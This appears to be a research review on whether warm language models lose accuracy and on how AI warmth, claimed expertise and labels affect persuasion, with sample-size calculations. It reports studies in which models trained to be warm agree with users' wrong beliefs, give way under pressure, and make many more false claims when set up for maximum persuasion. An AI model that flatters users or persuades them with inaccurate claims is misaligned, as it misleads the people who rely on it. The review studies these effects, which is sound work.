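Ibrahim and colleagues favour an explanation based on how people write. People soften hard truths, tell white lies and avoid contradicting each other to protect a relationship, so warm language often appears with tact and agreement in the text that models learn from. A model that learns to produce more warm language may also produce more agreement.

If this is right, warmth should cause the most additional errors when the correct answer contradicts the user. The extra 3.4 points when users stated wrong beliefs fit this prediction, and so does the larger average gap for sad users, whom people are especially reluctant to correct. But the warm versions also made more errors on ordinary trivia and medical questions where the user had stated no opinion, so reluctance to contradict people probably explains only part of the increase.

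*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) gave 13 small models short descriptions of 275 fictional characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. The models then responded in character to 4,950 prompts in which a user stated an opinion and asked for agreement. In nine models, the more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often. But in those nine, the average character agreed less often than the model did with no character (5% versus 36% for Llama 3.1 8B). So giving a model a personality does not necessarily make it sycophantic, but making that personality more agreeable often makes the model more sycophantic. The prompts asked for opinions, so agreeing was not necessarily a mistake.

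A second possible cause is the models' earlier training on people's ratings. If raters preferred pleasant answers to correct ones, the models already learned to link warmth with agreement, and warmth training may strengthen that link.

The rewritten training replies are a third possible cause of the lost accuracy. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to validate the user's feelings, give reassurance and write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend". Even with the facts unchanged, this could turn a flat correction into a gentle suggestion, and the researchers checked only 50 of the 3,667 replies. The models may then have learned to soften corrections from these examples. In that case, the results apply to an intensely supportive style, and a developer who wants only a polite and cheerful assistant might lose less accuracy.

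### Keeping the warmth without the errors

Developers can try to prevent the loss by choosing different training data. Shi and colleagues built a smaller set of 4,803 examples, most of them similar to the tasks in their tests. They made two versions, one that was warm throughout and one that matched the tone to the task: direct for maths, firm for correcting mistakes, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support.

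Even the version that was warm throughout left accuracy on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA within 3 points of the untrained models. However, it lowered the three models' honesty scores by 23, 9 and 13 points on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. Matching the tone to the task gave better honesty scores than constant warmth in all three models, although two still scored below their starting point. So warmth still seems to have a downside here, despite the paper's title. Matching the tone also made the models less empathetic than constant warmth did, and sometimes less empathetic than they were before any training.

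Accuracy also fell in a single trial that rewarded empathy directly. Shi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model by rewarding replies that another model judged empathetic. Its score for emotional support rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, but its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29%. The reward included a judgement of accuracy, but the judging model had no correct answers to check against.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried to train models to stay warm without giving way. The disagreeable persona is the user's. GPT-4o rewrote the users' messages in the training conversations to be blunt and sceptical, and the assistant's replies to be warm and calming. In four small models, training on these conversations made replies warmer and reduced compliance with harmful requests. When GPT-4o rewrote only the users' messages, compliance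 also fell, but two of the models became less warm, so keeping all four warm required rewriting the replies too.

The method may also help with factual mistakes, since making them and complying with harmful requests both involve giving way to the user. Cheung and Yang measured refusals of harmful requests, but not factual accuracy under pressure or agreement with wrong beliefs. Scores fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points on the one general knowledge test they ran.

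Instructing a model takes fewer resources than training it, but balancing warmth and accuracy is hard. Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts. It answered 74.6% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 62.0% under the Oxford team's warm instructions and 73.2% under plain ones. But its replies to people seeking counselling were less empathetic than under the plain instructions, apparently because it applied a warning against "unnecessary warmth" too strictly. When the instructions put accuracy first and warmth second, its replies were slightly more empathetic than under the plain instructions, and its TriviaQA score was nearly the same (73.0%).

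Newer models have a similar difficulty. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used models in 500 simulated conversations. In each, another model played a user who pressed for a particular answer over five messages. The study scored sycophancy separately from how well the model acknowledged the user's feelings, so that kindness alone did not count as sycophancy. The models tended to give way under sustained pressure. When told to put accuracy first, they gave way less but became cold and dismissive.

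Pulipaka and colleagues did not train any of these models to be warmer, so their results don't show how much accuracy a current model would lose from warmth training. All five models in the Oxford study date from 2024, and the newest ones that Shi and colleagues or Cheung and Yang trained are small models from 2025. In the Oxford study, GPT-4o lost less accuracy than most of the other models, but Llama-8B lost less on plain questions than models several times its size, so it's unclear whether stronger models are more robust. Companies also use more elaborate training than any of these studies did.

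A developer with a current model therefore has to run the check on that model. The original and warmth-trained versions should both answer the same questions asked plainly, by a sad user, and by a user who states a wrong belief. If possible, a third version should have the same training without the added warmth. If error rates are about 19% and 25%, as in the Oxford study, testing 100 questions gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is larger than the difference of about 6 points. With 500 questions, the margin is about 5 points, and somewhat less if the developer compares the two versions question by question.

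## Separating the effect of the argument from the effect of the speaker

Accuracy tests show how much users should believe each version of an assistant, but measuring how much they actually believe it requires experiments on people. In those experiments, both an assistant's arguments and its manner can change minds. If the arguments account for nearly all of the persuasion, a friendly tone and a claim to expertise can add little, whether or not they reinforce each other.

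### How far language models move opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a position on one of 707 political issues from 0 to 100. Most then talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for the position, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original change.

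A chat with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. Hackenburg and colleagues contrast this with smaller studies that found no advantage for conversation, including *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025).

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), participants had three to five rounds of conversation with a model that took one side in the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. Preferences shifted by more than they typically do after political advertising, and roughly a third of the shift remained over a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so an AI doesn't have to hide its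 aim to have an effect.

Whether AI persuades better than people depends on which AI and which people are compared. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from 7 studies with 17,422 participants. Language models and humans were about equally persuasive overall, but results varied widely with the model, topic and conversation design. With only seven studies, the average is weak evidence of how persuasive any particular assistant is.

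Newer models have been more persuasive than skilled humans. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition by 8.3. AI moved them by about 13. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human, so the AI's advantage did not depend on a label. But five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

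### Facts against rapport

In the 2025 experiments, each model received one of eight instructions at random. Models instructed only to be as persuasive as they could moved opinions by 8.3 points. Those instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, the most of the eight. The instruction closest to building rapport was to use deep canvassing, a doorstep campaigning technique in which the speaker draws out and listens to the other person's views before arguing. Models given this instruction did significantly worse than those instructed only to be persuasive.

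This is evidence against listening as a way to win political arguments, but it is a weaker test of warmth than it seems. The conversations averaged seven turns, and a model that uses the first few to ask questions has fewer left for arguments. Deep canvassing may have failed because it left less room for facts, even if people liked it.

Factual claims seemed to make the AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions, and for 75% among models with their developers' own training. The experiments did not vary who the speaker seemed to be, so they provide no estimate of how much of the rest, if any, the speaker's image explains.

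The 2026 experiments tested the role of information more directly by restricting how much the AI wrote and how fast. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly. In one condition, the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, which cut its checkable claims from around 37 per conversation to 12. It was then 4.2 points less persuasive and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

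Participants also rated the slower AI's arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale, and felt they had learned about 12 points less and were about 7 points less understood. Hackenburg and colleagues reasonably conclude that the restriction worked mainly by limiting information, but weaker rapport could also explain some of the lost persuasion. The slower AI seemed 7.5 points more human, but this didn't make up for the missing facts.

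In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and may have used stories when they had few good facts.

None of this shows that warmth is useless, because the models were rarely cold. Stafford notes in *Language models are persuasive* that politeness and civility were among the most frequent strategies in Lin and colleagues' experiments, where the models had instructions to be respectful.

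Dense facts may also persuade partly by making the assistant seem knowledgeable, just as good arguments made human speakers seem knowledgeable. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. GPT-4 also used more long words, which may have made it seem more authoritative, and offered more pleasantries and agreement. Comparing GPT-4 with a human therefore doesn't separate the effects of argument, apparent expertise and warmth.

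### More persuasive settings made less accurate claims

Telling the models to use facts also led them to make more false claims. Under this instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell by 14 percentage points in one experiment and 10 in another.

The contrast is sharper when every setting favours persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive models, instructions and training.

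| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation (approximate) | 0.9 | 6.6 |

The last row multiplies the two above it. Users of the most persuasive settings heard about seven times as many false claims.

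The falsehoods were probably a by-product of saying more, not the cause of the extra persuasion. One model persuaded no better when told to make information up, but this was a mild test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. The 2026 experiments provide better evidence, since accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants also seemed unable to tell them apart. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

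Nobody can calculate excess persuasion exactly for political opinions, but the less accurate claims deserved less weight, and participants apparently did not give them less. Instructing a model to sound more expert, like training it to be warm, may also change what it says. The model may make more factual claims, and more of them may be wrong.

### The same words from a different source

Researchers can isolate the speaker's effect by keeping the message the same and changing its stated author. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message on one of four little-discussed policies, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes. Some participants read that an "expert AI model" trained in US policy had generated the message, some read that a human policy expert had written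 it, and some saw no author. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages beforehand.

The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. Those labelled as expert AI were 0.1 points more persuasive than unlabelled ones, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. They were 1.0 point less persuasive than those labelled as human, which was also within the margin of error. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it.

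This study is one of the few direct tests of an AI's claim to expertise, but readers who saw the label learned both that the author was an AI and that it was an expert. Only 31% of readers who saw no label thought the author was an AI. If calling the author an AI made the message less convincing and calling it an expert made it more convincing, the two effects could have cancelled out. Testing expertise alone requires comparing an "AI" label with an "expert AI" label.

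A label could matter more in conversation, where users can react to the speaker. Much of the work on this uses dialogues about conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,044 believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it using evidence tailored to their reasons for believing it. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later.

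In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI's ability to reduce these beliefs depended on people knowing that it was an AI. They told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, whom many took to be human. They also varied whether GPT-4o wrote in its usual style or a more human-like one. Confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other poorly supported beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference, and the two did not interact significantly.

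The experiment is decent evidence against a large label effect but weak evidence about an interaction between label and style. The margin of error for comparing the two kinds of belief was about 2.4 points, and it should be roughly the same for comparing labels, since the groups were of similar size. For the interaction, the margin doubles to nearly 5 points, which is half the total effect on conspiracy beliefs.

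The human-like style was probably not warm either, judging by a later adaptation of its instructions in the supplement to *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*. The adapted instructions tell the model to add minor spelling mistakes, avoid compliments and go straight to its counterarguments, which can make a speaker seem more human but less friendly.

### When the label changed the result

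That supplement comes from *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), which found a clear effect of the label. The 554 participants had negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. Claude Sonnet 4 argued with them for three rounds, labelled as either an AI or a person (a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker). A control group chatted about the fire service instead.

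Participants' confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points when the model was labeled an AI and by 12.9 points when it was labeled a human, although its instructions were the same in both cases. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to find an AI more neutral and less threatening. Instead, participants rated the model as less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom to decide when it was labeled an AI.

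Expertise doesn't explain the difference. None of the three human labels claimed medical knowledge, and it made no difference which one participants saw. Perceived neutrality, an aspect of trustworthiness, is a better explanation. In a statistical analysis, it accounted for 3.9 points of the gap. But participants rated neutrality after the conversation, so some may have judged their partner neutral because they already agreed with the partner's view by then.

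The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the researchers left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Including them would shrink the gap from 5.9 points to about 4 if they had changed their minds as much as the AI-label group did, and to 1.7 if they hadn't changed their minds at all.

Warning people that an AI is biased can also make it less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had GPT-4.1 correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning reduced persuasion by 28%, leaving most of the effect intact. It also led participants to write more and argue more.

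People can also be more open to an AI than to a human. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung on matters of taste, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants believed they were talking to either a chatbot or another participant, but in both cases a language model argued for the opposite of their view. When they thought they were talking to an AI, they argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people described an AI's position as fixed or said that it couldn't really hold an opinion, so they presumably saw little point in trying to change its mind. Tomaino's account shows the direction of the label's effect but gives no effect sizes.

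### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Format | Topic | Comparison | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Text | Little-discussed policies | Expert AI or no label | No clear difference |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conversation | Conspiracies and other weak beliefs | AI or expert | No clear difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | Conversation | COVID-19 conspiracies | AI or non-medical human | AI less persuasive |
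| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Conversation | Economics | AI with or without a bias warning | Warning reduced persuasion |
| Tomaino | Conversation | Matters of taste | AI or another participant | AI more persuasive |

The format is part of the explanation. In a conversation, unlike in a fixed text, the user can reply, so a label can change what the user writes and therefore what the model writes next. Researchers who study conversations hold the model and its instructions constant but not its words, so the measured effect of a label includes any change it causes in the arguments. For example, a user who objects more may get better rebuttals or may use up the available turns.

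But Boissin and colleagues' result shows that conversation alone does not make labels matter. Labels can also matter in plain text. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes work by Ji and Zhang in which labeling corrections of health misinformation "AI-written" made them less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this effect.

The topic probably matters more. If someone believes that tax cuts pay for themselves, a chatbot can respond with figures, which are equally good whoever supplies them. Figures can't settle whether morning exercise is nicer, so the outcome there depends more on how hard people defend their preference, and Tomaino found a difference in how hard they do so.

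Health may also be different because people have more at stake. Standard theories of persuasion predict that higher stakes make people rely more on the arguments and less on the speaker, but Ballot and colleagues suggest that people who care about an answer treat its source as additional evidence. This is plausible for medicine, where few users can check a claim about a vaccine themselves. It remains a guess, since no experiment in the table compared health with another topic.

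The studies also compared the AI with different kinds of human. In Tomaino's study, the human was an ordinary participant, whom people might enjoy contradicting. In Boissin and colleagues' study, the human was an expert, and in Ballot and colleagues' study, the human had an elaborate cover story about learning to discuss difficult subjects. An AI could seem open-minded compared with one of these humans and pushy compared with another.

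Studies also differ on whether people see an AI as more neutral than a person. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala and Lu found that people were more receptive to opposing views from an AI, which they considered better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. Ballot and colleagues' participants, however, saw the AI as less neutral than a person. The team suspects that bad experiences with chatbots and news coverage of them have made people warier. Their participants were also vaccine sceptics, who might distrust a technology company's product more than most people do.

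Several of these results are related to how much participants argued back. In Tomaino's experiments, participants argued less and changed their minds more, while after DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning they argued more and changed their minds less. Ballot and colleagues found no clear difference in how much people argued in their heads, so a label can apparently also work through perceived neutrality. None of these experiments directly varied how much participants argued, for example by asking half of them to raise objections.

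### How much room this leaves for warmth and expertise

When a message is long and factual and people have few feelings about its subject, the speaker can add little to its effect. The upper end of Gallegos and colleagues' margin of error is 2 points, about a fifth of the message's total effect. An expertise label is unlikely to add more than that in a similar setting, and a friendly tone could strengthen the label's effect only modestly unless the label works much better when paired with warmth. An experiment would need several thousand participants to detect such an interaction.

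The limit doesn't apply to warmth, since none of these experiments compared a friendly speaker with an unfriendly one. It also doesn't apply to cues that make people suspicious. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning reduced an AI's persuasive effect by more than a quarter, while Gallegos and colleagues' expertise label added almost nothing. This fits Hovland and Weiss's conjecture that distrust reduces persuasion more than trust increases it. An assistant's manner may therefore matter most when it makes users suspect an ulterior motive, as flattery can.

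The speaker's image is likely to have a larger effect when the answer contains little argument. An assistant that tells the warfarin patient a few ibuprofen tablets will do no harm gives one unsupported assertion rather than 37 claims, and the only reason to believe it is that the assistant seems knowledgeable and honest. The subject is also medical, and the patient may have no opinion to defend. These conditions give the speaker's image more influence than it had in the political experiments. An assistant that explained the bleeding risk and named a leaflet to check would rely less on its image.

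Advice on personal choices is also promising to study, because facts settle fewer of these questions and arguing back seems to matter more. Warmth could make an assistant more persuasive, since people may not want to contradict a friendly one. But it could also make an assistant less persuasive, because warmth made chatbots seem more human in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, and people may argue more with something that seems to have a mind they could change. An expertise label might discourage arguing in either case. Researchers can test this by counting the objections users raise against each of the four versions of an assistant and measuring how far their opinions move.

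## Testing whether warmth and expertise together move opinions further

A direct test would vary both warmth and expertise in the same assistant, keep its arguments fixed, and measure users' beliefs before and after its answer. Several experiments come close, but none meets all of these conditions. In most of them the assistant does not claim expertise, and some measure a rating or a donation instead of a belief.

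### Donations, conspiracy theories and headphones

In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020), Weiyan Shi and colleagues tested chatbots that asked for charity donations using prepared strategies such as logical appeals and personal stories. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), Genç, Niforatos and colleagues report that chatbots people saw as sincere, warm and competent were more successful. This is only a correlation. People who have just decided to give may rate the chatbot more favorably, and generous people may also tend to give higher ratings. The result also doesn't show whether warmth helped more when the chatbot seemed competent.

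*Examining the Effects of Conversational Chatbots on Changing Conspiracy Beliefs about Science* (Wang and Tanes-Ehle, 2022) varied a chatbot's warmth and measured belief, but did not vary expertise. The 189 participants believed, or at least did not reject, a conspiracy theory about Covid-19 or climate science. Some read an article against the theory, and others got the same information from a scripted chatbot. A more empathetic version of the chatbot also made remarks like "many people find the science confusing".

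On a seven-point scale, belief in the Covid-19 theory fell by 0.18 points with the more empathetic chatbot and 0.03 with the less empathetic one. For the climate theory, the falls were 0.43 and 0.29. The difference was about 0.15 points on each topic, and neither difference was significant. Even with the two topics combined, the margin of error is about 0.3 points, which is more than the average participant's total change in belief, so the study is too small to show whether empathy helped. On Covid-19, the article also reduced belief more than the less empathetic chatbot did, perhaps because the chatbot's script, unlike current models, had no good reply when people objected.

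In *Can Chatbots Be Persuasive?* (2023), Schwede, Meyer and colleagues showed 288 German speakers a screenshot of a chatbot recommending headphones in a warm, competent or neutral style. The competent chatbot advertised its efficiency and abilities. In half of the chats, the chatbot also admitted a drawback of the headphones.

When the chatbot admitted a drawback, the warm style made the chatbot more convincing (5.37 out of 7, against 3.68 for the neutral style), and the competent style made its message more convincing (5.69 against 4.37). Both ratings predicted willingness to buy. If warmth and competence persuade people in these separate ways, their effects might simply add up. But no chatbot in the study was both warm and competent, and Schwede and colleagues call for testing the combination.

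One interaction in the results is relevant. The warm style raised the chatbot's persuasiveness rating more when the chatbot admitted the drawback as well as praising the headphones (about 1.7 points) than when it only praised them (about 0.6 points). Admitting a drawback is a sign of honesty, so warmth may be more persuasive when users have another reason to think the speaker is sincere.

The study also suggests that researchers can keep impressions of warmth and competence separate by writing the chatbot's lines themselves. The warm chatbot seemed no more competent than the neutral one (4.16 against 4.14), and the competent chatbot seemed hardly any warmer (4.32 against 4.21). In Kadambi and colleagues' live conversations, by contrast, each instruction changed both ratings.

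### The flood-barrier experiment

Yazan and colleagues' flood-barrier experiment has nearly the right design. It crossed warmth with a second cue and kept the arguments fixed, but the second cue was tailoring rather than expertise.

Participants first gave their occupation or field of study and their hobbies. The tailored assistant said it would use the participant's background to explain its answer, then drew analogies from that background. The untailored assistant went straight to the explanation. Otherwise the answers had the same structure: a one-sentence reply, three bullet points, and a closing line that encouraged the participant to reconsider the experts' budget. The warm versions added only greetings, praise and emojis.

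Participants rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100 before and after the assistant argued against the experts. Yazan and colleagues measured persuasion as the fall in this confidence, so scores could range from −100 to 100. Each average below comes from 100 to 103 people.

| | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Not tailored | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| Tailored | 4.4 | 8.2 |

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each lowered persuasion by about 7 points, but together they lowered it by only about 3. The difference of differences is 8.2 − 4.4 − 4.0 + 11.5, or about 11 points (p = .017).

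This result counts as reinforcement by the formula used for the four versions of the warfarin answer. But it would not help a developer who wanted to persuade people, because the warm, tailored assistant was still slightly less persuasive than the plain one, though the difference could be due to chance. A positive interaction means only that two cues do better together than their separate effects would suggest, and here the separate effects were negative. Researchers therefore need to report all four averages as well as the interaction. The average effect of warmth can also mislead. Across tailored and untailored assistants, warmth reduced persuasion by only 1.9 points, which was not significant, even though it clearly reduced persuasion when there was no tailoring.

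The true interaction is probably smaller than the estimated 11 points (95% confidence interval, about 2 to 21). The estimate's standard error was 4.7 points, so it had to be above about 9 points to reach statistical significance. Experiments of this size tend to exaggerate the effects they detect.

Yazan and colleagues suggest several explanations for the pattern but tested none of them. Praise and personal references may have looked like sales techniques. The emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent. Tailoring added about 21 words to each answer but no more information about the budget, which may have diluted the arguments. References to someone's hobbies may suit a chatty assistant but seem odd from a formal one, which could explain the interaction.

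The warm answers were nearly always more readable, so statistics can't separate the effects of warmth and readability. When the researchers adjusted for the warm answers' simpler text, the effect of warmth alone shrank by about a third and was no longer significant, but the interaction between warmth and expertise remained. Simpler text may also have made the answers sound less expert.

We can't tell from the experiment whether it did, because participants did not rate the assistant's expertise. They did rate what the paper calls competent trust, but the three questions were about whether the assistant was honest, unbiased and had integrity, which this report calls perceived sincerity. Participants who rated the assistant as more sincere moved further from the experts, while those who felt more secure and comfortable about relying on it moved less. Participants gave these ratings after deciding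 on the budget, so the decision may have influenced the ratings.

The budget decisions did not differ detectably between the versions. Of the people who first approved the budget, 57% switched to rejecting it, with each version's rate between 54% and 60%. Only 9.5% of those who first rejected it switched to approving it. This is weak evidence that manner doesn't affect decisions, because the margin of error for the interaction is about 23 percentage points. A yes-or-no decision also doesn't show smaller changes of opinion. No group reconsidered the budget without talking to an assistant, so some of the 57% might have switched anyway.

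The experiment is good evidence that surface warmth can make an assistant less persuasive, and somewhat weaker evidence that the effect of warmth depends on what else the assistant does. It is little help in predicting what would happen if the assistant claimed to be a specialist in flood defences. Such a claim doesn't refer to the user personally and needn't make the answer longer, so the explanations for the effect of tailoring mostly don't apply to it.

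### Authoritative fundraisers and outgoing debaters

Genç and colleagues came closer to varying expertise. They had 360 people chat for three minutes with GPT-4o, which was raising money for an invented wildlife charity. The chatbot sounded either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational, and the study tested all eight combinations. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

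Authority had no significant effect on donations, and it did not interact significantly with the other two traits. But the experiment had only about 90 people for each combination of authority and optimism, so it had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if the interaction was about 0.6 standard deviations or more. That would be a very large effect for a change of wording.

These traits also differ from warmth and expertise. An optimistic fundraiser can still be brisk. The authoritative chatbot said "we" instead of "I", asked no questions and avoided words like "perhaps". In a separate check with 193 people, only 59% correctly identified whether the chatbot was authoritative or submissive, and fewer than a quarter did when it was submissive and optimistic.

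Authoritative wording also did not make the chatbot seem more competent, but rational arguments did. Figures may therefore make an assistant seem more knowledgeable than a firm tone would. The pessimistic chatbots seemed less competent and less trustworthy than the optimistic ones but collected slightly more money (p = .05). If that result is real, a speaker can make a worse impression and still persuade better, perhaps because sad stories about animals are effective regardless of who tells them.

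*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) provides better evidence on warmth. A thousand people in the UK talked with GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a proposal on a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich. The researchers instructed the model to be outgoing or reserved, and to argue for or against the proposal.

Participants found the outgoing model warmer than the reserved one (3.42 against 3.03 out of 5), but the two moved opinions by almost the same amount (0.198 and 0.200 points). With about 500 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.12 standard deviations, so this kind of warmth probably had little effect on persuasion. An outgoing manner is not quite the same as kindness, and people also exchanged more messages with the outgoing model. Still, this is one of the larger tests of a warmer-seeming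 assistant. It doesn't show whether a claim to expertise would have changed the result.

Eder and colleagues also found that people are poor judges of what persuades them. Participants rated models that shared their opinion as more persuasive, warmer and more competent, but their opinions changed more after they talked to a model that disagreed. Part of this difference in opinion change may be an artefact, because people whose first answer happens to be extreme tend to give a milder one the second time, even if nobody has argued with them. No group in the experiment answered twice without a conversation. Even so, the finding is a reason to distrust studies that ask users how convincing an assistant was, including Schwede and colleagues' study of headphones.

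### Compliments and agreement

One argument for interference is that users become suspicious when an assistant seems too eager to win them over. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested something similar by varying friendliness and sycophancy independently. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with GPT-4o, which was either complimentary or neutral and either took the participant's side or kept presenting both sides. Participants then rated its authenticity, meaning how much it seemed genuine rather than just trying to please them.

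| | Presents both sides | Takes the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |

Taking the user's side made the neutral model seem more authentic and the complimentary model less so. The two effects differed by 0.86 points on a seven-point scale (p = .033), and lower perceived authenticity was associated with lower trust. Users seem to have accepted agreement or compliments alone but become suspicious when they got both. Sycophancy may therefore be harder to spot in an assistant with a neutral tone.

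The result is fragile because participants hardly noticed the compliments, rating the complimentary model 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral one 4.81. Attitudes to self-driving cars did not change significantly overall, but that average is a poor measure of persuasion. A model that takes each user's side pushes supporters and sceptics in opposite directions, so the changes would largely cancel out.

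Sun and Wang's experiment therefore supports one step in the argument for interference, that two pleasing cues can seem less sincere than one. It's unclear whether friendliness and a claim to expertise would have the same effect, because agreeing with someone is a more obvious way to please them than mentioning a speciality in drug safety. A friendly specialist might arouse suspicion mainly when it is selling something.

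### A month with a warmer model

All of these experiments tested a single short exposure, but many people use the same assistant every day. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 UK adults who talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

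The researchers controlled the model's manner with a steering vector they trained, a set of numbers that makes the model more relationship-seeking when added to its internal activity and less so when subtracted. They could set the strength anywhere from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm and personal). This gives finer control than written instructions, and users can't easily override it by asking the model to behave differently.

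In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People never found the warmer models more helpful, but they reported relying on them slightly more (by 2.7 points), for example by acting on their advice. The topic of conversation had a larger effect on reliance than the model's warmth did, with people assigned to emotional topics reporting 8.6 points more reliance than those assigned to political ones.

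After a month, people who had used the relationship-seeking models believed more strongly that AI is conscious, by 4.9 points, but there was no detectable difference after a single conversation (0.9 points). A ten-minute experiment could therefore miss a belief change that develops this slowly. The steering also made the models express emotions and claim personal experiences, so the change may have come from what they said as well as how they said it.

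Engagement and attachment peaked at a warmth strength of about 0.5, and the strongest setting put people off. An experiment with only two levels of warmth will underestimate what a more moderate version could do if its friendly version is past the peak. For comparison, Kirk and colleagues put the typical model released in 2025 at about 0.28.

The study did not vary expertise. Its results concern people's relationship with AI and their beliefs about it, so they don't show whether the warmer models would have been more persuasive about policy.

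### How many people the test needs

Many of these experiments were too small to detect a modest interaction. The number of people needed follows from the formula for the difference of differences, which combines four averages. If n people see each version and their changes in belief have a standard deviation of s, each average has a variance of s²/n. The four variances add up, so

standard error of the interaction = √(4s²/n) = 2s/√n

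In the flood-barrier experiment, s was about 24 points and n about 102, which gives a standard error of 4.7 points, the same as the published figure.

An estimate is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting one that large, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in total. The smallest interaction that an experiment can reliably detect is therefore

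2.8 × 2s/√n = 5.6s/√n

The table shows what this means if s is 24.

| True interaction, in points | People per version | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 150 | 600 |
| 5 | 720 | 2,900 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 4,500 | 18,000 |

An interaction of 3 points is a sensible target. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a conversation with an AI moved political opinions by 9.4 points, so 3 points would be about a third of a typical effect. An interaction of that size would matter to a developer, and a much larger one would be surprising.

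Measuring an interaction between warmth and expertise takes four times as many people as measuring an average effect of warmth of the same size, because the interaction is the difference between two comparisons that each use half the sample. If the interaction is half as large as the average effect, which is quite plausible, it takes sixteen times as many. A study can therefore be large enough to show that warmth matters but far too small to show whether it matters more when the AI seems expert.

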